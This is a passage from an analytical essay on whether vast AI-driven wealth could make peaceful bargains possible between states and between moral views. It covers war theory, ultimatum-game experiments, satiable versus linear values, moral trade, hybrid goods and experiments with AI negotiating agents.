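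Inspections are difficult because a state that opens its arsenal to rivals may show them how to defeat it. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) proposes "structured transparency", which uses methods such as redaction and limits on what inspectors can ask. Inspectors might learn, for instance, whether a laboratory was making a biological weapon without seeing the rest of its work.

If all this worked, it would largely solve the commitment problem, because B could keep its share without relying on A's promises. But there is little evidence that it would work. In the growth example, A ends up with more than thirty times B's output, so B's defences would have to cost less than a thirtieth of what A could spend on defeating them. A would also have far more AI resources to use against those defences, and Drexler's own truism is that "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart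 anything." Drexler also acknowledges that this much power to intervene suggests dystopian possibilities.

Secure borders would not guarantee B a share of the growth either. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and Davidson suggests that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by seizing the resources of the solar system. B could then keep its old 0.5 units but get almost none of the thousandfold increase. If B has logarithmic utility and an even chance of winning a war today, it would want a guarantee of about 21 units.

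Drexler thinks states could already do better than an arms race if they recognised the alternative. In *Coercive Cooperation* he blames their failure to do so on ignorance of what defence could achieve, military institutions organised around winning, and fear that a rival will exploit any restraint. His remedy is for a state that understands the opportunity to pressure one that doesn't. He prefers warnings to threats, in the economist Thomas Schelling's sense of the terms. A warning describes what a state would do anyway, such as defending its homeland, whereas a threat commits it to a punishment it might not want to carry out. The danger of an uncontrolled arms race would create much of the pressure, and arms manufacturers could keep their business by switching to defensive systems.

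This could work on a government that has misunderstood its own interests. It is riskier when the other government understands them and still distrusts the deal. Drexler writes that if a rival knows mutual security is feasible and still rejects it, this may signal hostile intent, and that further military preparations would be a natural response. But a weaker state might refuse because it doubts the inspections or expects to lose its leverage after signing. In *Don't Bet the Future*, Drexler warns that a state that thinks it is losing the AI race, rightly or wrongly, might resort to extreme measures, possibly including nuclear weapons. Pressure from a clear leader could therefore cause the war it was meant to prevent.

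### Refusing an unfair gain

Fearon's states care only about what they get, but people sometimes refuse a gain because someone else gets more. Economists study this with the *ultimatum game*, which Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Accepting an offer of $1 out of $10 is a Pareto improvement over both getting nothing, but many people refuse such offers. In typical experiments, people turn down about half of the offers below a fifth of the total.

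Similar resentment could cause a Paretotopian deal to fail. If A took 90 per cent of the enlarged pie, B might reject the deal, even though the remaining 10 per cent would make B far richer than it is today.

Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested whether people would still refuse offers when refusing cost them a lot of money. They ran the game in villages in north-east India with sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth about 1,600 hours of work at local wages. Proposers in most experiments make few low offers, which leaves little data on how people respond to them, so the researchers wrote instructions that encouraged low offers. As the stakes rose, responders became less likely to refuse the same share of the sum. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 refused.

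Robert Slonim and Alvin Roth found a weaker version of the same effect in Slovakia in 1998, when they varied the stakes by a factor of 25. These experiments are good evidence for the abundance argument. The villagers were risking real money, and very few were willing to give up months of income to punish a stranger.

The same evidence suggests that an unfair deal may survive because people are too poor to reject it. But the villagers were still poor when they decided. If people become rich before they settle the terms, a further gain may matter less to them, and they may again be able to refuse. An international agreement also differs from a game in which strangers divide money that neither of them owned before. Voters may have a history with the other side, and their leaders may lose office for accepting a humiliating share.

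### Stakes that money cannot divide

Fearon's third reason for war is that some things are hard to split, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He didn't think this explained much, because states can usually share the value of something they can't divide. One side can take it and pay the other, or they can take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Greater wealth should help by giving buyers more to offer.

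But Fearon observed that nationalism had made territory harder to trade, and some people regard an offer of money for their land as an insult. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict*, tested how such offers affect people in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. The questions covered issues such as giving up land, the refugees' right to return and the status of Jerusalem. The researchers counted an issue as sacred to anyone who rejected any compromise over it, whatever the benefits.

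Each participant read one of several versions of a hypothetical peace deal. The basic version required their side to compromise over the issue. Another added a material benefit, such as large amounts of aid. In a third, the enemy also made a symbolic sacrifice by giving up something sacred to its own people. The researchers then measured reactions such as anger and support for violence against the deal.

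Among participants who held the issue sacred, the material benefit increased violent opposition, while the enemy's symbolic sacrifice reduced it. Participants who cared about the issue but did not hold it sacred were less hostile to the material offer.

Morteza Dehghani and colleagues (2010) found a similar reaction to material offers in *Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program*. A small minority of the Iranians they surveyed treated nuclear energy as sacred, and offering them economic benefits to give it up made them angrier and more opposed to doing so. Atran and Ginges also worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication.

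These experiments show that offering money can backfire, but they are weaker evidence than the Indian games about what people would finally accept. The deals were hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by expressing outrage, while villagers who refused an offer lost real money. But the villagers were dividing a windfall, and nobody asked them to give up their homeland. The two sets of results are compatible if large sums overcome resentment over how money is divided but not the feeling that someone is trying to buy what should never be for sale.

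The symbolic results also suggest that even sacred disputes may have a bargaining range, since participants softened their opposition when the enemy gave up something that mattered to it. So Fearon may be right that few issues are indivisible by nature, even where side payments fail. But a thousandfold increase in wealth wouldn't make it easier for a government to apologise or recognise an enemy's claim.

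### The United States and China

Washington and Beijing both have reasons to prevent dangerous accidents with AI, but they have agreed on little so far. After a summit in September 2026, they announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which don't even use the same name for the subject of the talks. The American one uses "Super Intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses AI. In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

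Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The United States still restricts China's access to advanced chips, although it allows some sales under licence.

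The incident channel could partly address the problem of secrets by stopping one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it does not address the fear that one side will pull far ahead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Even the channel needs further bargaining. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

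## Which values can be satisfied with a small share of vast resources?

Some parties would be content with such a small share of vast resources that giving it to them would leave almost as much for everyone else. A rival who wants far more would then have little reason to fight them over it. It is hard to know how many people are like this, because someone who wants only a warm house today may want other things once she has it.

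### What a 1 per cent share is worth

Suppose the people who hold a satiable view score each outcome by

*s* = *r* ÷ (*r* + 0.000001),

where *r* is their share of all resources. A millionth of the total gives them a score of 50 per cent, and a hundredth gives them 99.99 per cent. People with a linear view score an outcome by the share itself, so 1 per cent of the resources is worth 1 per cent to them. If the two groups divide everything between them, they score as follows:

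| Satiable group's share | Satiable group's score | Linear group's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9998% | 50% |
| 1% | 99.99% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 99.01% | 99.99% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

If the satiable group's share falls from half to 1 per cent, its score drops by about a hundredth of a percentage point and the linear group's rises by 49 points. This isn't strictly a Pareto improvement on an equal split, because the satiable group loses something, but a very small favour in return would make it one. Two opposed linear groups can't make such a deal unless they find a hybrid good that serves both, because their scores otherwise add up to 100 per cent however they divide the resources.

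These percentages can be read as attitudes to risk. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay on how hard it is to reach a very good future, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure value by comparing certain outcomes with gambles. An outcome scores 99 per cent if having it for certain is as good as a 99 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. A satiable group with 1 per cent of the resources would therefore risk its share in a fight for the rest only if its chance of winning were above 99.99 per cent. A linear group with half the resources would fight if its chance of winning were above 50 per cent.

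The millionth in the formula reflects how rich the world is compared with the satiable group's wants, which stay fixed as resources grow. Suppose owning everything in today's world would give the group a score of 50 per cent. Owning half of it would then give 33 per cent, so the group would still have good reason to fight for more. If resources grew a thousandfold, 1 per cent of them would give the group 91 per cent, and if they grew a millionfold, 1 per cent would give it 99.99 per cent.

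### One galaxy for the majority

The Milky Way proposal applies this arithmetic to galaxies. The majority wants what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond it. All of them are very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals suffer very little. The utilitarian minority wants as many galaxies as it can get.

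Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. By leaving the Milky Way to the majority, the utilitarians would give up one 20-billionth of what they want. They would lose half of it if the majority insisted on half the galaxies instead, and the majority would then have ten billion galaxies to house the same hundred billion people.

Sharing is also easier because some people care more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, while others don't mind where their resources are. Remote galaxies may also be of little use. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on why we see no sign of aliens, the distant parts of an intergalactic civilisation would eventually be unable to communicate with each other. Someone who valued knowledge only when a whole civilisation could share it would gain little from expanding that far.

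*Stratified Utopia*, an online essay, proposes using nearby resources to satisfy "mundane" values and distant ones to satisfy "exotic" values, but puts the likelihood of something like this happening at about 5 per cent. It would require people with each kind of value to have comparable influence when the cosmos is divided up, and still to want different parts of it.

### Moral views with and without a ceiling

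The utilitarians in this example think there is no limit to how good the world could be, which makes their view *unbounded*. The majority's view seems to be *bounded*, meaning that value approaches a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask which of these views are "easygoing" and which are "fussy". On an easygoing view, a wide range of likely futures would be at least half as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach.

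Satisfying an unbounded linear view would take most of the galaxies. Most of those galaxies would probably also have to go to one very specific purpose, because the best uses of resources may produce far more value than ordinary good ones. If only pleasure matters, the best use might be to run a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, repeated as often as possible. A universe full of free and happy people could then fall far short of the best outcome.

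Many bounded views are no easier to satisfy than unbounded ones. Suppose a view caps the value of the whole universe, including any aliens beyond our reach. If a million flourishing worlds already exist, the next one adds almost exactly as much value as the one after it, because any short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight, so someone with this view would behave as if her values were linear.

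The ceiling might instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. It then matters whether good and bad things count together or separately. We can use a simple curve, *x* ÷ (*x* + 1), to compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a future with 5 units of good and nothing bad. If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the curve, the mixed future scores 0.90 and the purely good one scores 0.83. If we apply the curve to the good and the bad separately and then subtract, the mixed future's score falls to 0.41 and the other's stays at 0.83.

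On a large scale, counting goods and bads separately makes a view extremely demanding. Suppose one happy solar system gets us halfway to the ceiling on value, and one miserable system is equally bad. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) estimates that roughly 10<sup>22</sup> star systems are within reach. A single miserable one among them would cancel half the value of an otherwise perfect future.

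Counting happiness and misery together avoids this and produces an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. It implies that a future in which a million galaxies of misery exactly balance a million galaxies of happiness is no better than extinction, and that adding one happy solar system would make that future mostly great. They conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy.

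They ask which views are plausible, but a settlement has to satisfy the views people actually hold. Forethought doubts that common sense would ever favour giving up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. If that utopia filled one solar system, a linear view would accept far worse odds. This suggests that, on ordinary moral views, value has a ceiling. But many people also care about cruelty wherever it happens, and even with a galaxy of their own they might not be content if others did terrible things elsewhere. A small share is therefore enough only for people who can accept how everyone else uses the rest.

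### Generosity in a very rich world

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call the enormous wealth that superintelligence might create a "cornucopia". They imagine an economy in which 5 per cent of output could pay every person on Earth $40,000 a year and also provide excellent health care and entertainment. They calculate that this would require a world economy 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. They argue that the case for a basic income would then be stronger than today, because it would pay people more while redistributing a smaller share of output.

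They make a similar point about foreign aid. If a state were so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, whether it gave 0.1 per cent or nothing would matter enormously, and much more than whether it gave 1 per cent or 10. They conclude that when resources are this abundant, the priority should be to ensure that generosity never falls to zero. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a tiny quantity, and apply it to values that limited resources can satisfy and that few people oppose for any reason other than the resources required.

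In one of their examples, a planner cares mostly about people who want cheap meat and very slightly about animals. While the country is poor, she allows factory farming, but at some level of wealth she begins to discourage it. If the country becomes rich enough, the strength of her concern for animals hardly matters, as long as she has some.

This conclusion depends on the planner's other wants becoming less pressing as her wealth grows. Suppose she thinks that giving away one unit of resources is worth 0.001 on moral grounds. If her selfish utility is the logarithm of her wealth, *W*, an extra unit is worth about 1/*W* to her, so she starts to give once she has more than 1,000 units. If her selfish utility is linear, as it might be if she wants to own as many galaxies as possible, and every unit is worth 1 to her, she never gives anything, however rich she becomes.

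Self-interest might lead people to share even where kindness does not, at least before anyone knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Bostrom and colleagues use John Rawls's idea of a *veil of ignorance*, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing what position they will have in it. They argue that people today are partly behind a real veil, because nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, or where or when. Most actors value extra wealth less as they become richer, so they should want to insure themselves by agreeing that the winners will share some of their gains.

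This insurance is very valuable to someone with logarithmic utility. If she has an even chance of ending up with 999 units or with 1, the average is 500, but she would prefer any guaranteed amount above about 32. Someone with linear utility would want at least 500. Bostrom and colleagues think most people are also risk-averse about power, and would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling nobody's, not even their own.

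Any insurance argument has the weakness that people must sign up before they know the result. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that some places are already more likely than others to build the technology. A government has less reason to insure itself against losing once it becomes confident of winning, and no reason after it has won.

### Sharing with digital minds

The most extreme proposals for unequal division concern conscious computer programs. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a *super-beneficiary* if it gets far more wellbeing from the same resources than a human can. They give many reasons why digital minds might qualify, including that such minds could be cheap to run, think thousands of times faster than people, copy themselves almost instantly and enjoy pleasures that never became boring. If the energy that keeps one person alive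 for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life.

A total utilitarian would therefore want nearly all resources to go to digital minds, and might let humanity die out if it were no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

| Policy | Share for digital minds | Share for humans |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100% |
| B | 100% | 0 |
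| C | 99.99% | 0.01% |

They say that policy C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B for a total utilitarian, and that ordinary humans may find it "90+%" as desirable as A. The utilitarian figure simply subtracts the human share, treating it as worth almost nothing, while the human figure is a guess about how quickly human wants run out. Under the formula used earlier, 0.01 per cent of all resources would give humans a score of 99 per cent. For that share to give a score of 90 per cent instead, humans would have to score 50 per cent with about one part in 90,000 of all resources.

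The guess also requires far more growth than Drexler's example. If the world became a thousand times richer, 0.01 per cent of it would be a tenth of what humanity has now. The world would have to become ten thousand times richer for humans to keep what they have, and a million times richer for them to have a hundred times more. Shulman and Bostrom assume wealth many orders of magnitude above today's, but their compromise would be disastrous for people at the scale Drexler uses.

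They think the greater challenge is making the arrangement last. Digital minds could soon outnumber and outvote humans. If every mind had a right to the same basic income, the payment could fall below what a human needs to survive. Each digital mind might want very little, but their total demand would have no limit if their population could keep growing. The human share would therefore need protection from that growth.

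Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on reproduction, such as requiring anyone who creates a new mind to deposit enough money for its upkeep. They also suggest building a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the arrangement. This might keep humans safe, but they ask whether it is acceptable to engineer minds' preferences to secure their consent, especially when those minds have no say before they exist.

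### Do human wants run out?

Everyday experience suggests that most human wants weaken as people satisfy them. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) cites several studies in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. It also cites research which found that rich countries have often passed the point where using more resources adds much to wellbeing.

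Logarithmic utility is not evidence of satiation, though, because it has no upper limit. Suppose a party with logarithmic utility owns half of today's resources, and the world then becomes a million times richer. A 1 per cent share would give it only 68 per cent of the gain it would get from owning everything, compared with the 99.99 per cent score in the satiable example. The research on countries is better evidence of satiation, but it describes people buying things that exist today.

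There is also a serious argument that wealth will make people's spending more linear. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought writes a person's utility as

*U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*),

where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral aims. The function *f* flattens out, while *g* is roughly a straight line. Economists call such preferences *quasilinear*. Suppose *f*(*x*) is 100 ln(*x*) and *g*(*y*) is simply *y*. She spends on herself until another unit there is worth no more than 1, which happens at 100 units, and everything beyond that goes to her moral aims. With 100 units she gives nothing, with 1,000 she gives 90 per cent, and with a million she gives 99.99 per cent.

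A very rich person could spend nearly all of her money on moral aims, even weak ones, if her other desires are satisfied first. Forethought accepts that most cosmic resources would probably go to whichever aims satiate last, but doubts that those aims would be good ones. Someone might want thousands of blissful copies of himself, or an endless series of temples to his god. The desire to outrank a rival may also never be satisfied.

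Billionaires' giving is a weak test of what people want once they are very rich. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* puts billionaires' total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of that income. Bostrom and colleagues imply a higher rate, about 10 per cent, for the ten richest Americans. Both figures count against the idea that wealth turns people into philanthropists, but they don't show that billionaires lack linear aims, because the money they reinvest might serve an unlimited desire for influence or pay for later gifts.

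Even a weak linear desire for resources could make a small share unsatisfying. Suppose a woman values each of her first 10 units of resources at 10 and every further unit at 0.01. If the world contains 1,000 units, her first ten give her 91 per cent of the value she could get from owning everything, so she seems satiable. If it contains a million units, the same ten give her only 1 per cent. Her tastes haven't changed, but there are now so many further units that their combined value to her far exceeds that of the first ten. Growth had the opposite effect on the satiable group, so vast abundance makes small shares acceptable only to people whose wants have a limit.

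The timing of a bargain also matters for such people. Forethought makes this point using *Nash bargaining*, a standard model in which the parties choose the split that maximises the product of their gains from a deal. Suppose the woman and a linear rival start with nothing and divide 1,000 units. Under the model, she gets 10 and her rival gets 990. If she already owned her first 10 and they bargained over the other 990, they would split those equally and she would finish with 505. Her rival should therefore want to settle before she has her first 10 units, and she should want to wait until she has them.

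### What each side could complain of

Which group the arrangement favours depends on whether we compare scores or resources. With a 1 per cent share of resources, the satiable group scores 99.99 per cent, slightly above the linear group's 99 per cent, but the linear group has 99 times as many resources.

Neither comparison is neutral. Using the scores means treating the best possible outcome as equally important on both views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this assumption has an absurd implication. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If the best outcome always counts the same, that discovery should have made each life on the linear view matter less than a billionth as much as before. Counting galaxies instead means treating resources as equally important to people who want them and people who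 have no use for them.

The linear group could complain that even 1 per cent is a terrible waste. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that the reachable universe could support roughly 10<sup>35</sup> human lives over its remaining lifetime, so 1 per cent could support 10<sup>33</sup>. The satiable group could give up 99 per cent of that share and still score 99 per cent. A total utilitarian would see the group as refusing nearly 10<sup>33</sup> happy lives to keep one percentage point of its score.

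The satiable group has a different worry, which is that a neighbour with 99 per cent of the resources could probably use them to take the rest. The group's safety would depend entirely on the guarantees discussed in the previous section. The group would also have little room to change its mind. Forethought thinks that reflection with the help of superintelligent advisers might lead more people to linear views, but if the group adopted such a view after the division, the other galaxies would already belong to others.

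A group that needs only a small share could also object to the principle of giving little to people who ask for little and almost everything to people who can never have enough. That gives anyone with even a slight desire for more a reason to exaggerate it. Groups whose wants really are limited have almost nothing to gain by lying, but others may not be able to identify them.

Forethought recommends giving a small fraction of cosmic resources to views that are easy to satisfy, because this would leave nearly everything for other uses. This is good advice for whoever divides the resources, particularly if they are unsure which moral view is right. But it doesn't resolve the conflict between two linear groups that want the remaining 99 per cent for incompatible purposes.

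## How much can trade between moral views achieve?

Two groups with linear values can't settle their dispute by giving one of them a small share, because each values every extra galaxy as much as the last. They might still do better by trading than by just dividing the galaxies. If they care about different things, each may be able to give up something it values little in exchange for something it values a lot.

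### Trading across a moral disagreement

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) gives the example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat, since he doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Paul thinks the several hundred dollars a year that this raises is well worth a less convenient diet. Victoria used to give only about $100 a year to such causes, but she is happy to give more to roughly double her effect on animal suffering.

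Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. Two charities that swap a car for a new website are not engaged in moral trade, even if both think the world gains, because they would make the same swap if they agreed about ethics. Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat would count, even if the stranger cared only about the money.

People can trade even when they are directly opposed on an issue. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. If the charities are equally effective, the two gifts cancel out, and both donors would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam, an anti-poverty charity they both support. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about how effective the charities are. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective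 as the other's. Each then sees the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own cause, so they should still prefer Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their own campaign.

Sometimes two parties can't agree on any single option. Ord imagines two people who would achieve more by spending Sunday afternoon on one project than by working separately, but who each think their own project matters more. Say each values an afternoon working alone on their own project at 1, a joint afternoon on their own project at 1.8 and a joint afternoon on the other's at 0.9. Neither will agree to join the other, but tossing a coin to choose the project gives each an average of 1.35. They could also alternate from week to week, or the winner could move some charitable donations to the loser's favourite cause.

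### Trust and what would have happened anyway

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria needs what he calls *factual trust*, or confidence that Paul is keeping his side of the bargain when she can't see what he eats. As with ordinary contracts, the parties can check each other's receipts or deposit money that a cheat would forfeit. Moral views can also make people more or less trustworthy. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong will keep it when nobody is watching. Most consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would think it right to break a deal if they could do so without penalty or damage to their reputation.

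Victoria also needs *counterfactual trust*, or confidence that Paul would not have given up meat anyway. If he was about to do so for his health, she gains nothing from the trade. Even Paul may not know what he would have done. The problem is rare in ordinary trade, because a greengrocer clearly wouldn't have given the vegetables away. Ord sees no way for contract law to solve it, and longer agreements make it worse, since it is harder to say what someone would have been doing in ten years' time.

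The prospect of payment can also make people behave worse. A man who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping someone will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas. He doubts it would make trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers they strongly believed did more harm than good.

The best-known real examples involve votes. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, and each agreed to vote for the other's candidate. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the result, and Nader kept a vote towards the 5 per cent national share his party needed for federal funding. A federal appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. Repledge, a 2012 website, would have let Republican and Democratic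 donors give matching amounts to charity instead of to opposing campaigns, but it closed before it had arranged any exchanges. Its founder had asked the Federal Election Commission for advice, and the commissioners split three to three.

Ord doubts that moral trade could achieve as much as ordinary trade, partly because counterfactual trust is hard to establish. But he thinks the gains could be large, since opposed charities alone have budgets of billions of dollars a year.

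### What rival views could exchange after AGI

Forethought expects much larger gains from trade in the far future, because groups may still want different things when technology is very advanced. One group might want rocky planets to live on while another wants to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Groups may also prefer different places, as in the Milky Way proposal, or want their resources at different times. They may also differ in how much risk they will accept, which would still matter because even an advanced civilisation might not know whether aliens had already settled a distant galaxy. Different predictions about the future, one reason people trade shares today, might be a weaker reason to trade if everyone had superintelligent advice.

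Such differences can produce enormous gains. Someone who discounts the future at 5 per cent a year values 131 units of resources in a century no more than one unit today. A patient group could therefore offer her one unit now in exchange for almost 131 later. Forethought compares this to a millionaire who loves Roman coins that show Julius Caesar. He might collect most of them while owning a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most other owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a minority who cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds well, if doing so was cheap.

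Two parties with linear values have fewer such opportunities, especially if they also value a benefit equally whenever it occurs. In that case, neither will give up resources to receive the rest sooner. Neither will give up resources to avoid risk, because a linear party is indifferent between one galaxy for certain and a 50% chance of two. If they also don't mind where their galaxies are or what they contain, they have nothing to swap. They can then both gain only by finding a single use for the galaxies that both of them value.

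### Hybrid goods

A *hybrid good* is a use of resources that scores well on two or more moral views. In Forethought's example, one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom. The two groups might create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise.

To see how much this could achieve, suppose each group controls one galaxy. Each scores the best use of a galaxy at 1 and the other group's favourite use at 0. If they go their separate ways, each gets 1. If they devote both galaxies to a hybrid that is a fraction *h* as good as the best use on each view, each gets 2*h*:

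| Quality of the hybrid, *h* | Each group's score |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 |

The groups gain only if the hybrid is more than half as good as what each would have done alone. Even a perfect hybrid only doubles their scores, whereas the patient group got almost 131 units for one.

With *n* groups and *n* galaxies, a hybrid gives each group *n* × *h*, so they all gain if *h* is above 1/*n*. Ten groups would all gain from a hybrid only 15 per cent as good as each group's ideal, because each would score 1.5. But a good hybrid is harder to find when it has to satisfy more views. Suppose each additional group reduces the hybrid's quality by 30 per cent. Two groups would then score 1.4 each, three would score 1.47 and four would score 1.37. Seven would score only 0.82 each, so they would do better apart.

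A small group can more than double its score by trading with a much larger one, although the two groups' combined score can never more than double. Suppose one group has nine galaxies, another has one, and *h* is 0.8. If they pooled all ten, each would score 8, and the large group would refuse because it could score 9 alone. But if they devoted five galaxies to the hybrid and the large group used the other five as it liked, the large group would still score 9 and the small one would score 4, the most it could get without making the large group worse off. If the large group bargained harder, it could score up to 9.75, leaving the small group with the 1 it started with.

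All this depends on how good hybrids would be, and Forethought is pessimistic about them when both views are linear. The best use of resources on each view may be so specific that no compromise is nearly as good on both. Suppose the most efficient source of bliss is the sugar-cube computer from the previous section, and a blissful mind that is also wise needs a thousand times as much hardware to produce the same amount of bliss. To the group that wants bliss, a galaxy of hybrids is then worth at most 0.001 times as much as a galaxy used only for bliss. If each group contributed one galaxy to make hybrids, the bliss group would get at most 0.002, compared with 1 from using its own galaxy for bliss.

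### When similar views have less to trade

People may gain more by trading with someone whose values are very different from theirs than with someone whose values are similar. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important, but they worship different gods. Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have more in common with each other than with Claudia, but each may gain more by trading with her.

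Annie and Bob want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If both think that worshipping two gods at once doesn't count as worship, even their best compromise is worth nothing to either. Claudia might be content with a forested planet with a shrine in one clearing. If she and Annie each consider that 90 per cent as good as their own ideal, pooling their resources would raise each of their scores from 1 to 1.8.

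Utilitarians could face the same problem. Two people might agree that only pleasure matters and that more of it is always better, but disagree about which experiences are the most pleasant or what kind of computer can have them. Each might then think that the machines filling the other's galaxies feel very little pleasure.

Similarity doesn't always prevent trade. If Annie and Bob worshipped the same god but disagreed about whether to worship on Saturday or Sunday, one temple could serve both almost perfectly. Small differences prevent trade when they concern the feature that gives a resource nearly all its value.

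### What AI delegates could change

Forethought predicts cheap AI delegates and binding contracts, which could largely solve the problem of factual trust. Paul's delegate could prove to Victoria's that he had kept to his diet, perhaps without revealing anything else about his life.

Victoria could not learn from a contract whether Paul would have given up meat anyway. A very capable delegate might predict what he would have done, but Paul would have a reason to hide his plans, and his own delegate might help him. Better bargaining also can't create a hybrid where none exists. Delegates might discover one that nobody had thought of, but they could not make Annie accept a temple to Bob's god.

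Experiments with current AI agents offer some evidence on whether delegates can make deals with little human effort, and on who benefits. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company, which makes the Claude models, ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents, which had $100 each to spend, then haggled without further human help. In the version of the market whose deals the employees carried out, the agents agreed 186 sales worth just over $4,000 in total. Afterwards, 46 per cent of participants said they would pay for such a service.

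Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

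The employees with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, the average rating was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The volunteers were colleagues trading small items, so companies with large sums at stake might pay closer attention.

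*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage among nine older models that bargained over the prices of real products. Stronger models got better prices as both buyers and sellers, though the seller's model mattered more. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model sold to the same weak buyer, but by only 2.6 points depending on which model bought from the same weak seller. Some buyers' agents also spent more than their users could afford.

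A delegate's success may also depend on who instructs it. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that bargained for them. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained in person, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. The researchers call skill at instructing agents "machine fluency" and warn that it could become a new source of inequality, according to Marginal Revolution's blog post *Agentic interactions* (2025), which quotes the paper's abstract. Anthropic, however, found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its sales or prices.

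Reaching more agreements may also conflict with winning a large share of the gains. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on the same model. In about 120,000 negotiations, friendly agents reached more deals but got less from the deals they made, while dominant agents got more from theirs.

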